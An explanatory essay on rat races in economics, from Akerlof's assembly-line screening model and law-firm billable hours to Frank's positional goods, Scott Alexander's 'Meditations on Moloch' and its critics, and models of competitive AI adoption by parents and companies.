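# The Rat Race as a Model of Competition to Deploy AI

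## Akerlof's assembly line and what economists mean by a rat race

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) race one another to release new models, and companies that buy AI race to put it to use. Economists define a rat race as a contest for relative position in which extra effort is worthwhile for each contestant but largely wasted for the group. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is little more than a tiring way to live, so a contest may be fast and exhausting without being a rat race. Whether the AI races are rat races depends on what the companies compete for, how much of their effort is wasted, who gains, and whether all of them would do better by slowing down together.

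### Hidden ability on the line

The standard model of the rat race comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1976 paper *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, which also covers sharecropping and statistical discrimination. The model appears in the section on working conditions, where the working condition is the speed of an assembly line.

Workers differ in ability, but employers can observe only the output of a whole assembly line, so each worker is paid the line's average output. On a mixed line, able workers earn less than they produce and less able workers earn more. Able workers would like to separate themselves from the others, but saying they are able doesn't help, since anyone would say that. They can instead take a job on a faster line. The faster pace is unpleasant for everyone but worse for less able workers, so if the line runs fast enough, only able workers will accept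 it, and its average output and pay will be high. To avoid sharing output with less able colleagues, able workers end up working faster than they would if employers could see their ability.

Economists call this screening, which means offering terms that only people with a hidden quality, such as ability, will accept, so that their choice reveals it. Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, cites Akerlof for the case where the job a person applies for reveals the hidden quality, alongside insurance markets, where the amount of cover a customer buys reveals it.

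To illustrate the argument with numbers that are not Akerlof's, suppose an able worker produces 20 a day and any other worker produces 10, whatever the speed of the line. Half the workers are able. Working at speed S causes discomfort equivalent to losing S in daily pay for an able worker and 2S for anyone else. If everybody works on one slow line, at speed 0, average output is 15 and everyone earns 15.

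That arrangement does not last. An employer can open another line at speed 2 and offer 18. An able worker who moves there nets 18 − 2 = 16, which beats 15. Any other worker would net 18 − 4 = 14 and stays put. The employer gets workers who produce 20 each and keeps 2 per head. But once the able have left, the slow line produces and pays only 10 per worker, so the people still on it would now prefer 14 and apply to the faster line too. To keep them out, its employer has to speed it up until they no longer gain by moving. Meanwhile, other employers bid for the able, which pushes their pay up to the full 20. The process stops when 20 − 2S = 10, at S = 5. (The less able are then indifferent, and the example assumes that they stay where they are.) The able net 15, as they did at the start, and the others have dropped from 15 to 10. Nobody has gained, and half the workforce works at a faster pace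 that adds nothing to output, although each step made sense for whoever took it.

It is tempting to conclude that in a rat race none ends up better off. That is a special case. If a share p of the workers is able, the slow line pays 10 + 10p, while the able net 15 after the split whatever p is. With 40 percent able, the slow line pays 14, so the able gain 1 from the race and the others lose 4. With 60 percent able it pays 16, and the split makes everyone worse off. Even then one slow line for all cannot survive, because an employer can always tempt the able away with a line that is slightly faster and pays slightly more. (Nor are separate lines stable in that range: an employer could lure everybody back to a slow one at a profit. The example then has no resting point.)

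The table shows each worker's pay minus discomfort. It also includes the case in which employers can see each worker's ability and pay them the value of what they produce.

| | One slow line | Fast and slow lines | Ability visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half able: able worker | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Half able: other worker | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Half able: average | 15 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 40% able: able worker | 14 | 15 | 20 |
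| 40% able: other worker | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% able: average | 14 | 12 | 14 |

Who loses from the race depends on what it is compared with. If everyone would otherwise work on one slow line, the less able lose most, because the race ends what is in effect a subsidy from their abler colleagues. Compared with a world where employers can see ability, the less able lose nothing and the able lose 5 each, entirely from having to prove their ability. On average, workers lose the same amount in both comparisons, and that amount is the waste caused by the race.

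The example leaves out a benefit of screening because it assumes that output doesn't depend on which worker stands where. Often it does, and then screening can raise output. *The Rat Race Revisited* (van Boxtel, 2023) models a worker of skill θ as producing θI at a firm of size I, so output is highest when the best worker is at the biggest firm. Firms screen with a task of difficulty e, which takes effort e/θ from the worker and produces nothing. If firms give up screening, nobody wastes effort, but the bigger firm is as likely to get the weaker of the top two workers as the stronger. When workers cannot change jobs, the bigger firm sets its task at e = θ₂(θ₁ − θ₂)I₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two workers' skills and I₂ is the size of the smaller firm. When rivals can poach, difficulty rises to θ₁θ₂I₂. A poacher doesn't need to screen, since anyone who holds the hard job must be good. Poaching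 therefore bids up the good worker's pay, which gives the weaker worker more reason to apply, so the bigger firm has to make its task harder still.

If the workers have skills of 3 and 2 and the firms have sizes of 50 and 10 (again an illustration), sorting the workers correctly yields an output of 170, against an average of 150 with random placement. Without poaching, the better worker puts effort worth about 7 into the task, so sorting is worthwhile. With poaching, that effort rises to 20, which cancels the entire gain. Whether it would be good for such firms to call off the screening therefore depends on the magnitudes as well as the structure of the contest.

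### Billable hours

The best-known test of the idea, *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996), studied large law firms, in which junior lawyers, called associates, work in the hope of becoming partners, who own the firm and share its income. Sharing income sets off the race because a partner who brings in extra money keeps only part of it, so every partner has some reason to slack and wants new partners who will work hard anyway. Partners can't easily tell which associates will do so, but firms record the hours each associate bills to clients, and partners use that record when they decide on promotions.

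*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) presents a formal model of the rat race in law firms. Lawyers differ in how burdensome they find effort, and only they know how much. Retiring partners sell their shares to the next generation, so they profit from having recruited people who find long hours easy. Firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, which sorts lawyers by their tolerance for work, and associates in every firm work more than the efficient number of hours. Hours play the role that line speed plays in Akerlof's assembly line. A single firm cannot easily fix this, because if it cut hours while other firms did not, it would attract the applicants who most want short hours, the people its partners would least like to share profits with.

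To test whether promotion works this way, Landers and colleagues surveyed lawyers on what counts toward partnership. Bleakley (1997), in *Rat Race*, a note published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports the answers. Partners ranked the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. But no partner knows every associate's work well, and groups within a firm campaign for their favorites, so partners fall back on hours, which nobody can dispute. About a third of partners called hours a very important indicator of quality. Associates, however, ranked hours as the most important factor in promotion.

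That is decent evidence that hours serve as a signal. It does not by itself show that the hours are too long, which depends on what associates would prefer. Landers and colleagues concluded from data they collected at two firms that associates do work too much, and later surveys support this, though none is strong evidence. In an online poll for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, which the magazine described as unscientific, 84.2 percent of 2,377 respondents said they would earn less in exchange for lower billable-hour requirements, and 31.9 percent favored cutting hours by a fifth. People who feel overworked are presumably more likely to answer such a poll. According to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*, more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates in a survey by the recruiting firm Major, Lindsey & Africa would give up some salary for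 fewer billable hours, while partners seemed content with their bargain, as one would expect of people who have already been promoted.

A contest of this sort can arise even when workers know no more about their ability than employers do. Barlevy and Neal describe a model by Bengt Holmström in which everyone learns about a young worker's talent by watching output. Young workers put in extra effort to look talented. Employers expect this and discount for it, so on average the extra effort fools nobody, but a worker who stopped would look less talented than the rest. No individual can profitably stop in Holmström's model, though the effort is not necessarily excessive.

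### When the reward itself is a rank

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, describes a similar contest without hidden information. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) uses the example of job candidates' suits. If some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the others look shabbier than before, although their own clothes have not changed. The interviewer may know exactly what every suit cost and how good every candidate is, but the candidates still compete because there is only one job. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in the 1970s for a good whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A positional externality is the loss one person causes others by moving ahead of them in a ranking.

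Suppose two equally good candidates want a job worth 100 to either of them, and a suit costs 20 (the figures are invented). If neither buys the suit, each has an even chance of getting the job, which is worth 50. If only one buys it, that candidate's chance rises to 80 percent, for a net value of 80 − 20 = 60, and the rival's chance falls to 20 percent, which is worth 20. If both buy, each has an even chance again and nets 50 − 20 = 30. Buying therefore gives a candidate 60 instead of 50 if the rival does not buy, and 30 instead of 20 if the rival does. This makes buying a dominant strategy, which is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Both candidates buy and get 30, though both would have preferred the 50 they would have had if neither had bought. A game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to an outcome that all like less than mutual restraint is a prisoner's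 dilemma.

Akerlof's assembly line differs from a prisoner's dilemma in two ways, although people often use "rat race" and "prisoner's dilemma" interchangeably and the suits example more or less fits both. First, neither choice is dominant, because an able worker's best choice depends on what the other able workers do. In the earlier case where 60 percent of workers are able, if the only alternative to the slow line is the one at speed 5, an able worker nets 15 by moving. Staying nets 16 if the other able workers stay, but 10 once they have gone. Second, the players are unequal. Both job candidates would sign an enforceable promise to wear old suits, but on a line where 40 percent of workers are able, the able workers would refuse any such agreement because the race leaves them 1 better off.

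A contest for rank is also wasteful only if rank matters more in some parts of life than in others. Frank (2005) illustrates this with two thought experiments in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others get six than two weeks where others get one. Because they will give up space to be ahead in housing but won't give up free time to be ahead in vacations, they work too much and spend too much on houses. If rank mattered equally in both, an equal pull toward longer vacations would offset the pull toward bigger houses, and people's choices would not be distorted. Frank compares this to two rival countries that overspend on weapons because falling behind in arms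 is more dangerous than falling behind in comfort.

Hypothetical choices are weak evidence, but larger samples provide some support. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 study by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who found in a random sample of Swedes that income and cars are highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety are not. Frank also offers market data. He and two colleagues compared 181 US school districts in 2000, measuring inequality as the ratio of a high-earning family's income (the 95th percentile) to the median family's. An increase of one in that ratio was associated with a median house price about $38,000 higher, in a sample where the average was just under $125,000. Frank interprets this as middle-income families being forced to keep up. Another possible explanation is that rich buyers bid up the price of scarce land, which would happen even if nobody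 cared about rank.

Frank mostly does not blame envy for this race. Many rewards depend on relative spending, however people feel about their neighbors: the better-dressed candidate gets the job, and in the United States getting a place in a decent school means buying an expensive house. The link between schools and house prices is the root of the "two-income trap" for families who need a second salary to keep up. Because millions of buyers cannot negotiate an agreement to spend less, Frank proposes higher income taxes on top earners, modeled on pollution charges. *Cardinal Sins?* models competition for status and finds that people mostly consume more than they would without status concerns. Yet the allocation that maximizes total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were under competition, because the planner in effect charges them for the harm that their spending does to those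 below them.

### Are the long hours really wasted?

The extra effort may produce a good deal, though the argument so far assumes it produces little. In the model of rank-based pay in *Rank-Order Tournaments* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), a worker's output is their investment in skill plus luck, so whoever tries harder to win also produces more. In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) tested how a contest affects working time. They paid students $25 to try out a tablet program in rooms of four. Each student had to work for 10 minutes and could continue for up to 40. In some rooms the student with the highest output won an extra $30, and 55 percent of the students in those rooms worked the full 40 minutes, compared with 7 percent of those on fixed pay. Effort and output rose by more than 80 percent, and the employer's cost per unit fell by over 30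 percent.

The students had nothing to signal, since the job was a one-off, and the employer wanted the work. So a contest can lengthen hours without any screening, and those hours can be useful. But when Miller and colleagues instead paid students by the piece, at about the same cost per unit, they got the same effort, which suggests that the reward for output produced the effort and the rivalry added little. Three of the four students in each competing room also got no bonus for any extra time they put in. Half an hour of work on a tablet is also very different from seven years at a law firm.

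Barlevy and Neal argue that long hours at law firms help identify good partners. In their model, neither young lawyers nor anyone else knows which of them would make good partners, and giving them more tasks reveals more of the talented ones. Good partners are so much more productive than merely competent lawyers that a planner who cared only about total welfare would also assign heavy workloads. On this view, an associate's 70-hour week is a test of talent whose benefits outweigh the burden. They point out that among lawyers with about ten years' experience, those who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours sharply, even though their hourly wages often rise. This fits their model, but it fits a rat race about as well, since somebody who has left the race no longer needs to signal. Their stronger objection to Landers and colleagues is that every associate in the earlier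 model becomes a partner, whereas real firms dismiss many associates.

McClure and Lee (2024) raise a parallel objection to Frank in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*. They argue that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time, and that an analysis of positional spending that leaves this process out misjudges the results. If people who bought luxuries to show off helped fund goods that are now ordinary, some of their spending was less wasteful than it looks. That seems right for goods that get cheaper as producers gain experience, but hard to apply to a house whose main attraction is that it is bigger than the one next door.

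The other defense is that people choose their hours. In May 1985, the US government's Current Population Survey asked employees whether they would rather work the same hours, more or fewer at the same rate of pay. Shank (1986) reported that only 8 percent wanted fewer hours and less money, about a quarter wanted more of both, and well over half wanted no change. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Overemployment mismatches* (2007) recounts that other surveys put the share of Americans who would prefer shorter hours as high as 50 percent, and that the share is lower when respondents can also choose to earn more. It also notes that some analysts doubt people would act on what they tell an interviewer.

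Even a reliable 8 percent would be weak evidence against the rat race, because people answering a question about their own hours take everyone else's as given. Neither job candidate would want to save the price of the suit while the rival keeps wearing one, since that means 20 instead of 30, but each would like both of them to save it. They chose their suits freely and would still welcome a rule against them. To learn whether employees are in the same position, a survey would have to ask whether they would want shorter hours if the people they compete with worked shorter hours too.

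## The two-income family and the rats in "Meditations on Moloch"

Like those employees, a family deciding whether both parents should take jobs faces a choice that depends on what others do. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander gives such families as the sixth of fourteen examples of "multipolar traps", in which competition makes many independent actors give up something they all value, and none can stop alone. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the name for the incentives that keep a system going even when everybody in it hates it. His other examples range from arms races to cancer.

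Alexander doesn't call any of his fourteen examples a rat race or draw on Akerlof. Education, the eleventh, is most like Akerlof's screening, because employers judge applicants by their college, so students compete for places whether or not they expect to learn much. But the two-income family is the closest match to Akerlof's rat race overall, because a house in a good school district is a positional good and families work longer to get one.

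### Two incomes and the same house

The example of the two-income family comes from Elizabeth Warren's book *The Two-Income Trap*. A second salary lets a family outbid its neighbors for a house near good schools. Once most families have a second salary, houses cost more and everybody lives where they would have lived anyway.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two similar families want the only house for sale in a good district, and each values living there at 20. A family with two incomes outbids a family with one, and families with the same number of incomes have an even chance of getting the house. A second job takes away time at home and security worth 6 to the family, and everything the job earns after expenses goes into the bid. The table shows one family's expected payoff.

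| | Other family has one income | Other family has two incomes |
|---|---|---|
| One income | 10 | 0 |
| Two incomes | 14 | 4 |

Taking a second job is a dominant strategy because it leaves a family 4 better off whatever the other family does. Both families therefore take second jobs and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each, with the same chance of getting the house, if neither did. Alexander thinks only a government willing to ban second jobs could stop this.

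The table leaves out some people who gain. Whoever sells the house gets the higher price, and would lose from any pact between the buyers. The second jobs also produce something, unlike the extra speed on the assembly line in the earlier example. Society therefore loses less than the families do.

A month before the essay, Alexander examined the evidence in *Book Review* (2014), a post about Warren's book, and was more doubtful there. By Warren's inflation-adjusted figures, average family income rose from about $40,000 in the 1970s to about $70,000 in the 2000s, mostly because wives took jobs. Warren estimates that $13,000 of the extra $30,000 went to taxes, $4,000 to child care and $3,000 to a second car. The remaining $10,000 went to education, housing and health insurance, so the family had slightly less left for everything else than before ($17,045, down from $17,834). Home values are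 the best sign of a bidding war. Between 1984 and 2001, the median rose 78 percent for couples with children and 26 percent for childless couples, while houses barely grew in size.

Families also lost a form of insurance. If a husband lost a $40,000 job and could find only a $30,000 one, a wife at home could take a job and earn the missing $10,000 after expenses. A family that has committed both salaries to a mortgage has no such reserve, and it is exposed to the loss of either job.

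Alexander nevertheless has trouble reconciling the theory with the numbers. Families were spending only about $4,000 a year more on housing, and husbands were earning about $3,000 more, so if housing were the only reason, wives would have taken $30,000 jobs to cover the remaining $1,000. Adding preschool and college, for which parents also compete, makes the theory "a little more believable". The effect of schools on house prices also looks modest. In one of Warren's sources, 5 percent higher test scores added almost $4,000 to the price of a house. At that rate, even a 50 percent difference, far more than schools could plausibly produce, would add $40,000 to houses that typically sold for $200,000 to $300,000.

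Living in a good school district may also be worth less than parents think. *Book Review* cites a Brookings Institution report in which differences between school districts explained 1.1 percent of the variation in students' test scores and differences between schools another 1.7 percent, while family background and differences between individual students explained about 90 percent. If parents overrate good districts, better information may be the remedy. In the table, a second job is worthwhile only if half the value of living in the district exceeds 6, so families who learned that it was worth 10 rather than 20 would each keep one parent at home, without an agreement or a ban. Better information wouldn't help players in a real prisoner's dilemma, who already know their payoffs. However, parents also pay for safety, which test scores don't measure.

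Alexander compares the second income to a stimulant. In an earlier, only half-serious essay, he argued that modafinil, a drug that lets people sleep less, should stay illegal. If everybody took it, he reasoned, sixteen-hour workdays would become normal, the extra income would go into bidding wars over positional goods, and people would own about as much as before. That conclusion depends on what people buy. Spending the extra income on houses in a few favored districts mostly raises the price of those houses, but if people spend it on things companies can make more of, they do end up with more.

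### Rats and garment makers

In the fourth example, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. If that makes them 10 percent more likely to survive and breed (an invented figure), a sect that starts as 1 percent of the population will be 99 percent of it within a hundred generations. The island still has ten thousand hungry rats, but almost no art. This happens even if no artist changes its mind, because the artists leave fewer descendants. Any sect that takes up art again dies out the same way.

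In the fifth example, a garment maker in a cutthroat industry runs a sweatshop and might like to pay the workers more. But the company would then have to charge more for its clothes, and cheaper rivals would drive it into bankruptcy. Many of the rivals may want to pay more too, but none can risk it without a firm guarantee that the others won't undercut them.

Alexander draws a general rule from these cases. People or animals competing for something get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. Everyone's relative status ends up about the same as before, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. This repeats until they have nothing left to sacrifice.

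The rule fits the rats better than the garment makers, because low wages also make clothes cheaper. If the garment makers all agreed to raise wages, they would help workers at the expense of customers, some of whom may be no richer than the workers.

Alexander's mechanism, unlike Akerlof's, needs no hidden ability. Families have to outbid each other for a house even though the seller knows what each one is offering. The penalty for holding back can also be much harsher in Alexander's examples. Akerlof's less able workers stay on the slow line and earn 10, while Alexander's artistic rats die and his generous garment maker goes bankrupt. A race that eliminates those who hold back soon leaves nobody who would vote for a slower pace.

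Alexander lists the two-income trap among the ten examples in which competition is this intense, but it seems out of place there. A family that lives on one salary gets a worse school district, so it loses rank, as in Frank's account of positional externalities, but it doesn't disappear.

### Why people are not all reduced to subsistence

If the rule held everywhere, there would be no art now. Alexander names four restraints that have kept it from taking full effect. The first is excess resources. While there is more than enough for everyone, people can do things that don't help them compete. The second is physical limits, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let slaves eat and sleep. The third is that competition often rewards serving what people value. A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers will accept, and politicians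 have to please voters. The fourth is coordination, which combines an agreement with some way of enforcing it. Governments, guilds, schools and groups of friends all do this.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. Stimulants reduce the need for sleep, and machines need none. Digital minds that can copy themselves could multiply until they had used up any surplus. The internet helps people organize, but technology also allows untraceable trade that no authority can police.

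The need to serve people's values restrains companies less when they stop needing people. Suppose a robot could pick coffee better and more cheaply than a human. The plantation would fire its pickers, and competition would no longer give it any reason to care how they live. If machines eventually did every job more cheaply, most people would also have no wages to spend, so companies would have little reason to serve them as customers.

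Alexander's hope also rests on a machine. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had persuaded him that machines able to design smarter machines might improve so quickly that one of them would get far ahead of everything else and could suppress its competitors permanently. If that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, shared human values, it could protect people from competition for good. Under mutual restraint, the contestants agree to slow down, but here one of them wins and the outcome depends on the winner's values. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Earth a Status Report*, a response to the essay, is wary of ending competition at all. He argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for the decay of large systems, and that a world government could decay too.

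### Mowshowitz and Ricón

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) goes through the fourteen examples in "Meditations on Moloch" and objects that the world mostly doesn't look like them. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, employers don't often pay only the minimum wage, and most people caught in Malthusian traps, where population grows to the limit of the food supply, still have lives outside work. A follow-up post, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what the competitors compete on, but plenty of value remains, so competition must be imperfect. Few real markets come close to perfect competition in the economists' sense, which requires, among other things, many sellers of identical products, free entry to the market and fully informed buyers.

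This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition has to consume everything. It is a weaker answer to the claim that a particular contest is a rat race, because a rat race doesn't need perfect competition. Law firms are not identical, for example, and their associates may still work too many hours. Alexander also accepts that people today have much that they value, and the four restraints are meant to explain why. The disagreement is about how strong the restraints are and how long they will last.

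Mowshowitz also suggests, though he admits the claim still needs justifying, that people give up "slack" (room to do something other than compete) mainly so that others will notice. In his account, the sacrifice usually brings little or no gain in efficiency. This explanation is much closer to Akerlof's model than to the story of the rats, and it would describe an associate who stays late because the partners count hours.

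In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander credits Mowshowitz with the term "slack" and places the best results somewhere between total competition and total slack. For example, if selection is too harsh, a species may never evolve eyes, even though eyes would help it win. With no selection at all, a few individuals might develop eyes, but eyes wouldn't spread.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, José Luis Ricón thinks Alexander portrays people as too selfish and underrates their ability to write rules for themselves. Rats that could negotiate might limit how much they eat and punish cheats. Humans escaped the rats' situation when innovation took off in the Industrial Revolution, and fertility in advanced economies has since fallen below two children per woman. Ricón also points out that sweatshops like the garment maker's tend to pay more than the workers' other options. He adds that an owner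 who doesn't care about the workers isn't trapped, because that owner wants to pay low wages.

Ricón is less convincing on the coffee robot. He argues that the pickers could do other work, or that customers who cared enough could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. But Alexander worries that machines will eventually do the other work more cheaply too, and pickers who depend on customers' goodwill are in a weaker position than pickers whom the plantation needs.

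Ricón's best proposal concerns Alexander's third example, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so they all earn nothing. If every farm ran a filter for $300 a month, each would earn $700. But a single farm that switched its filter off would then earn $999, so the others would switch theirs off too. Ricón suggests a contract that binds nobody until all thousand farmers have signed it, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. A farmer who refuses to sign can no longer count on $999, because the contract then binds nobody and everyone goes back to earning nothing. Somebody might still hold out for a bribe, and Ricón accepts that a court might then have to decide whether the farmers had any right to pollute the lake.

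Such a contract works best when everyone knows who the contestants are, a court can check what they do, and newcomers can't easily join. House buyers meet none of these conditions. There are millions of them, and a family that hadn't signed could outbid those that had. Garment makers could sign a contract more easily, but they would be forming a cartel, and a new company could undercut it by paying workers less. Ricón mostly skips the two-income trap.

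Both critics make an exception for very advanced AI. Mowshowitz concedes that the defenses that have held so far would fail against artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) or any similarly powerful optimizer. Ricón thinks a superintelligence could in principle respect people's rights, but says nobody yet knows how to build one.

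## Companies and households that adopt AI to keep up

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues tested whether a rat race drives adoption, meaning the use of AI by a household or company that did not build it. In their model, parents care about how their child does compared with other students now and about the skills the child will have later. If other students get ahead by using AI, parents may let their child use it too, even if they expect it to weaken the child's reasoning in the long run.

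### Parents of teenagers

The main experiment took place in spring 2025 with 993 American parents of children aged 13 to 18. The researchers asked each parent for the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their teenager. Parents gave four answers, one each for if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred received a real prize, which depended on their answer for the percentage closest to the real share. If that answer was higher than a randomly drawn cash bonus, the parent received the subscription. Otherwise, they received the cash. Parents therefore did best by answering honestly.

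Average willingness to pay was more than 60 percent higher when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did. It rose by about $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI.

All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI for a semester later scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when they worked without it. On average, these parents thought AI improved students' skills before reading this and harmed them afterwards. They would still pay as much for the subscription as the other parents, and other teenagers' use of AI affected them just as strongly. But 57 percent of them would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

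When asked why they let their own child use AI, about 20 percent of parents who favored a ban mentioned that children who don't use it fall behind. This was the most common type of answer.

Another possible explanation is social learning, in which parents may pay more for a popular product because its popularity suggests that it is good. If so, learning that many teenagers use AI should improve parents' opinion of it and make them less keen on a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two smaller experiments. In one, 200 parents considered a ban in a state where either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI, and support was about the same in both. In the other, 674 parents learned that either 40 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI, according to samples from earlier surveys. The higher figure raised their estimates of AI use but had no significant effect on how they rated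 AI's quality, how important they thought AI skills were, or whether they wanted a ban. Social learning is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though samples of this size could miss a modest effect.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept only the 49.9 percent who passed a comprehension check on how the prize worked. Each parent filled in all four figures together, which may have encouraged some to make them rise. A second experiment with 999 parents left out the sentence about AI's benefits, and the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

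Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be easier to escape than a true prisoner's dilemma. In the 200-parent experiment, most said they would not let their child use AI if other children didn't. For these parents, allowing AI is not a dominant strategy, so if a school got its students to stop, most families would have little reason to start again. But 43 percent of the parents who read the warning still didn't want a ban, and mutual restraint would leave them worse off.

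The study ends by suggesting that fear of falling behind also leads companies to invest too much in AI, for example in data centers that will never pay for themselves. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute repeats the suggestion in *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025). The suggestion is a conjecture because no companies took part in the experiments.

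### Companies that share their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a different way for companies to harm one another by adopting AI. When a company replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and every company in the sector loses sales. Alexander worried about a coffee plantation that no longer needs its pickers, but the companies in this model still need the workers they replace as customers.

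The model has N identical companies. Automating a task saves a company s, the difference between the worker's wage and the cost of the AI. The sector loses ℓ in sales, the part of the worker's lost income that the worker would have spent there. Because the companies share the sector's sales equally, the company that automates keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Once a company has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα. The company stops when this cost equals its gain, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the companies chose a share together to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

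Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI does the task for 0.3, so the saving is s = 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay and would have spent half of the remaining 0.7 in the sector, so the sector's lost spending is ℓ = 0.35. Let k = 1.

| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income (100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide together | 35% | +0.061 | 76 |
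| Five companies compete | 63% | +0.022 | 56 |
| Very many companies compete | 70% | 0 | 51 |

With very many companies, each saves 0.49 in labor costs per task, averaged over all its tasks. It also loses 0.245 in sales and spends 0.245 on fitting the AI to its work, so its profit is the same as before AI. Automating 70 percent of its tasks is still a company's dominant strategy, even if it foresees this, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does.

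A pact would have to include nearly everyone. If four of the five companies in the table agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would automate 42 percent of their tasks, while the fifth would stay at 63 percent and benefit from their restraint. The contract that Ricón proposed for fish farms would prevent this, because it binds nobody until all have signed. But it also needs a court that can check compliance, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that companies cannot verify how much of a rival's work AI does.

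So far the model resembles the polluted lake more than a rat race, because no company is trying to get ahead of another. An extension adds that motive. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, a company that automates more than its rivals also takes a larger share of the sector's sales. When they all automate more, their shares stay the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If AI produces 10 percent more per task and sales before AI were 20 percent above the wage bill (both figures are invented), very many competing companies would automate about 79 percent of their tasks instead of 70, and each would earn about 0.03 less per task than before AI. The automation rate that maximizes their joint profit would still be 35 percent.

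Customers may gain from this race, however. In the basic model, companies produce as much as they did before AI and have to cut prices to sell it all. With the same starting sales, prices fall by about a fifth when companies automate 70 percent of tasks. Workers are still worse off because their income falls by about half, but anyone whose income comes from elsewhere is better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the damage as a pure loss to both workers and owners, but they count wages and profits in money and acknowledge that this understates what buyers gain when AI raises output.

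The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With five companies, the tax is 0.28 and lowers automation from 63 to 35 percent. If there is a Red Queen effect, the tax has to be higher. A tax on profits or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would leave automation unchanged, because neither affects what a company gains by automating one more task. If only one country taxed automation, it might drive automation abroad.

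In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens (2026) supports the automation tax but rejects the conclusion about basic income in *The AI Layoff Trap*. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay. The paper's June 2026 version, however, gives basic income a larger role once AI does almost all work. At that point, full automation maximizes joint profit, and the remaining problem is how to distribute the income.

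### How much demand disappears?

The trap depends on displaced workers not recovering their income. If they all found equally good jobs, ℓ would be zero and companies would automate the right amount. If they found better ones, companies would automate too little, since each would get only a fraction of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect displaced workers to lose income, because those displaced in the past had large, lasting falls in earnings.

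The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the sector. In an extension that relaxes this assumption, their spending narrows the gap between what companies do and what would be best for them jointly, but usually doesn't close it. The shortfall in total demand may still be small. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calibrates a model of the whole economy in which extra spending by owners and other workers offsets 85.8 percent of the fall in demand from workers exposed to AI. The remaining shortfall is 0.36 cents per dollar of AI profits, so even if those profits reached 10 percent of GDP, it would be less than 0.04 percent of GDP. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what has happened.

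Lower interest rates could make up for the rest of the lost spending. Automation shifts income toward owners, who save more of it, and in a smoothly working economy the extra saving lowers interest rates until someone else borrows and spends the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their tax would then be unjustified. They argue that the loss is real if rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. Their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so it can't show how often either condition holds.

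The economist Brian Albrecht makes a broader criticism in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He criticizes a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which layoffs that are rational for each company add up to a catastrophe, but much of his criticism applies here too. He objects that the scenario stops at the first step, when workers lose income and spend less, and leaves out what happens once the services those workers provided become much cheaper. *The AI Layoff Trap* does include falling prices, but they don't affect how much people spend in the sector.

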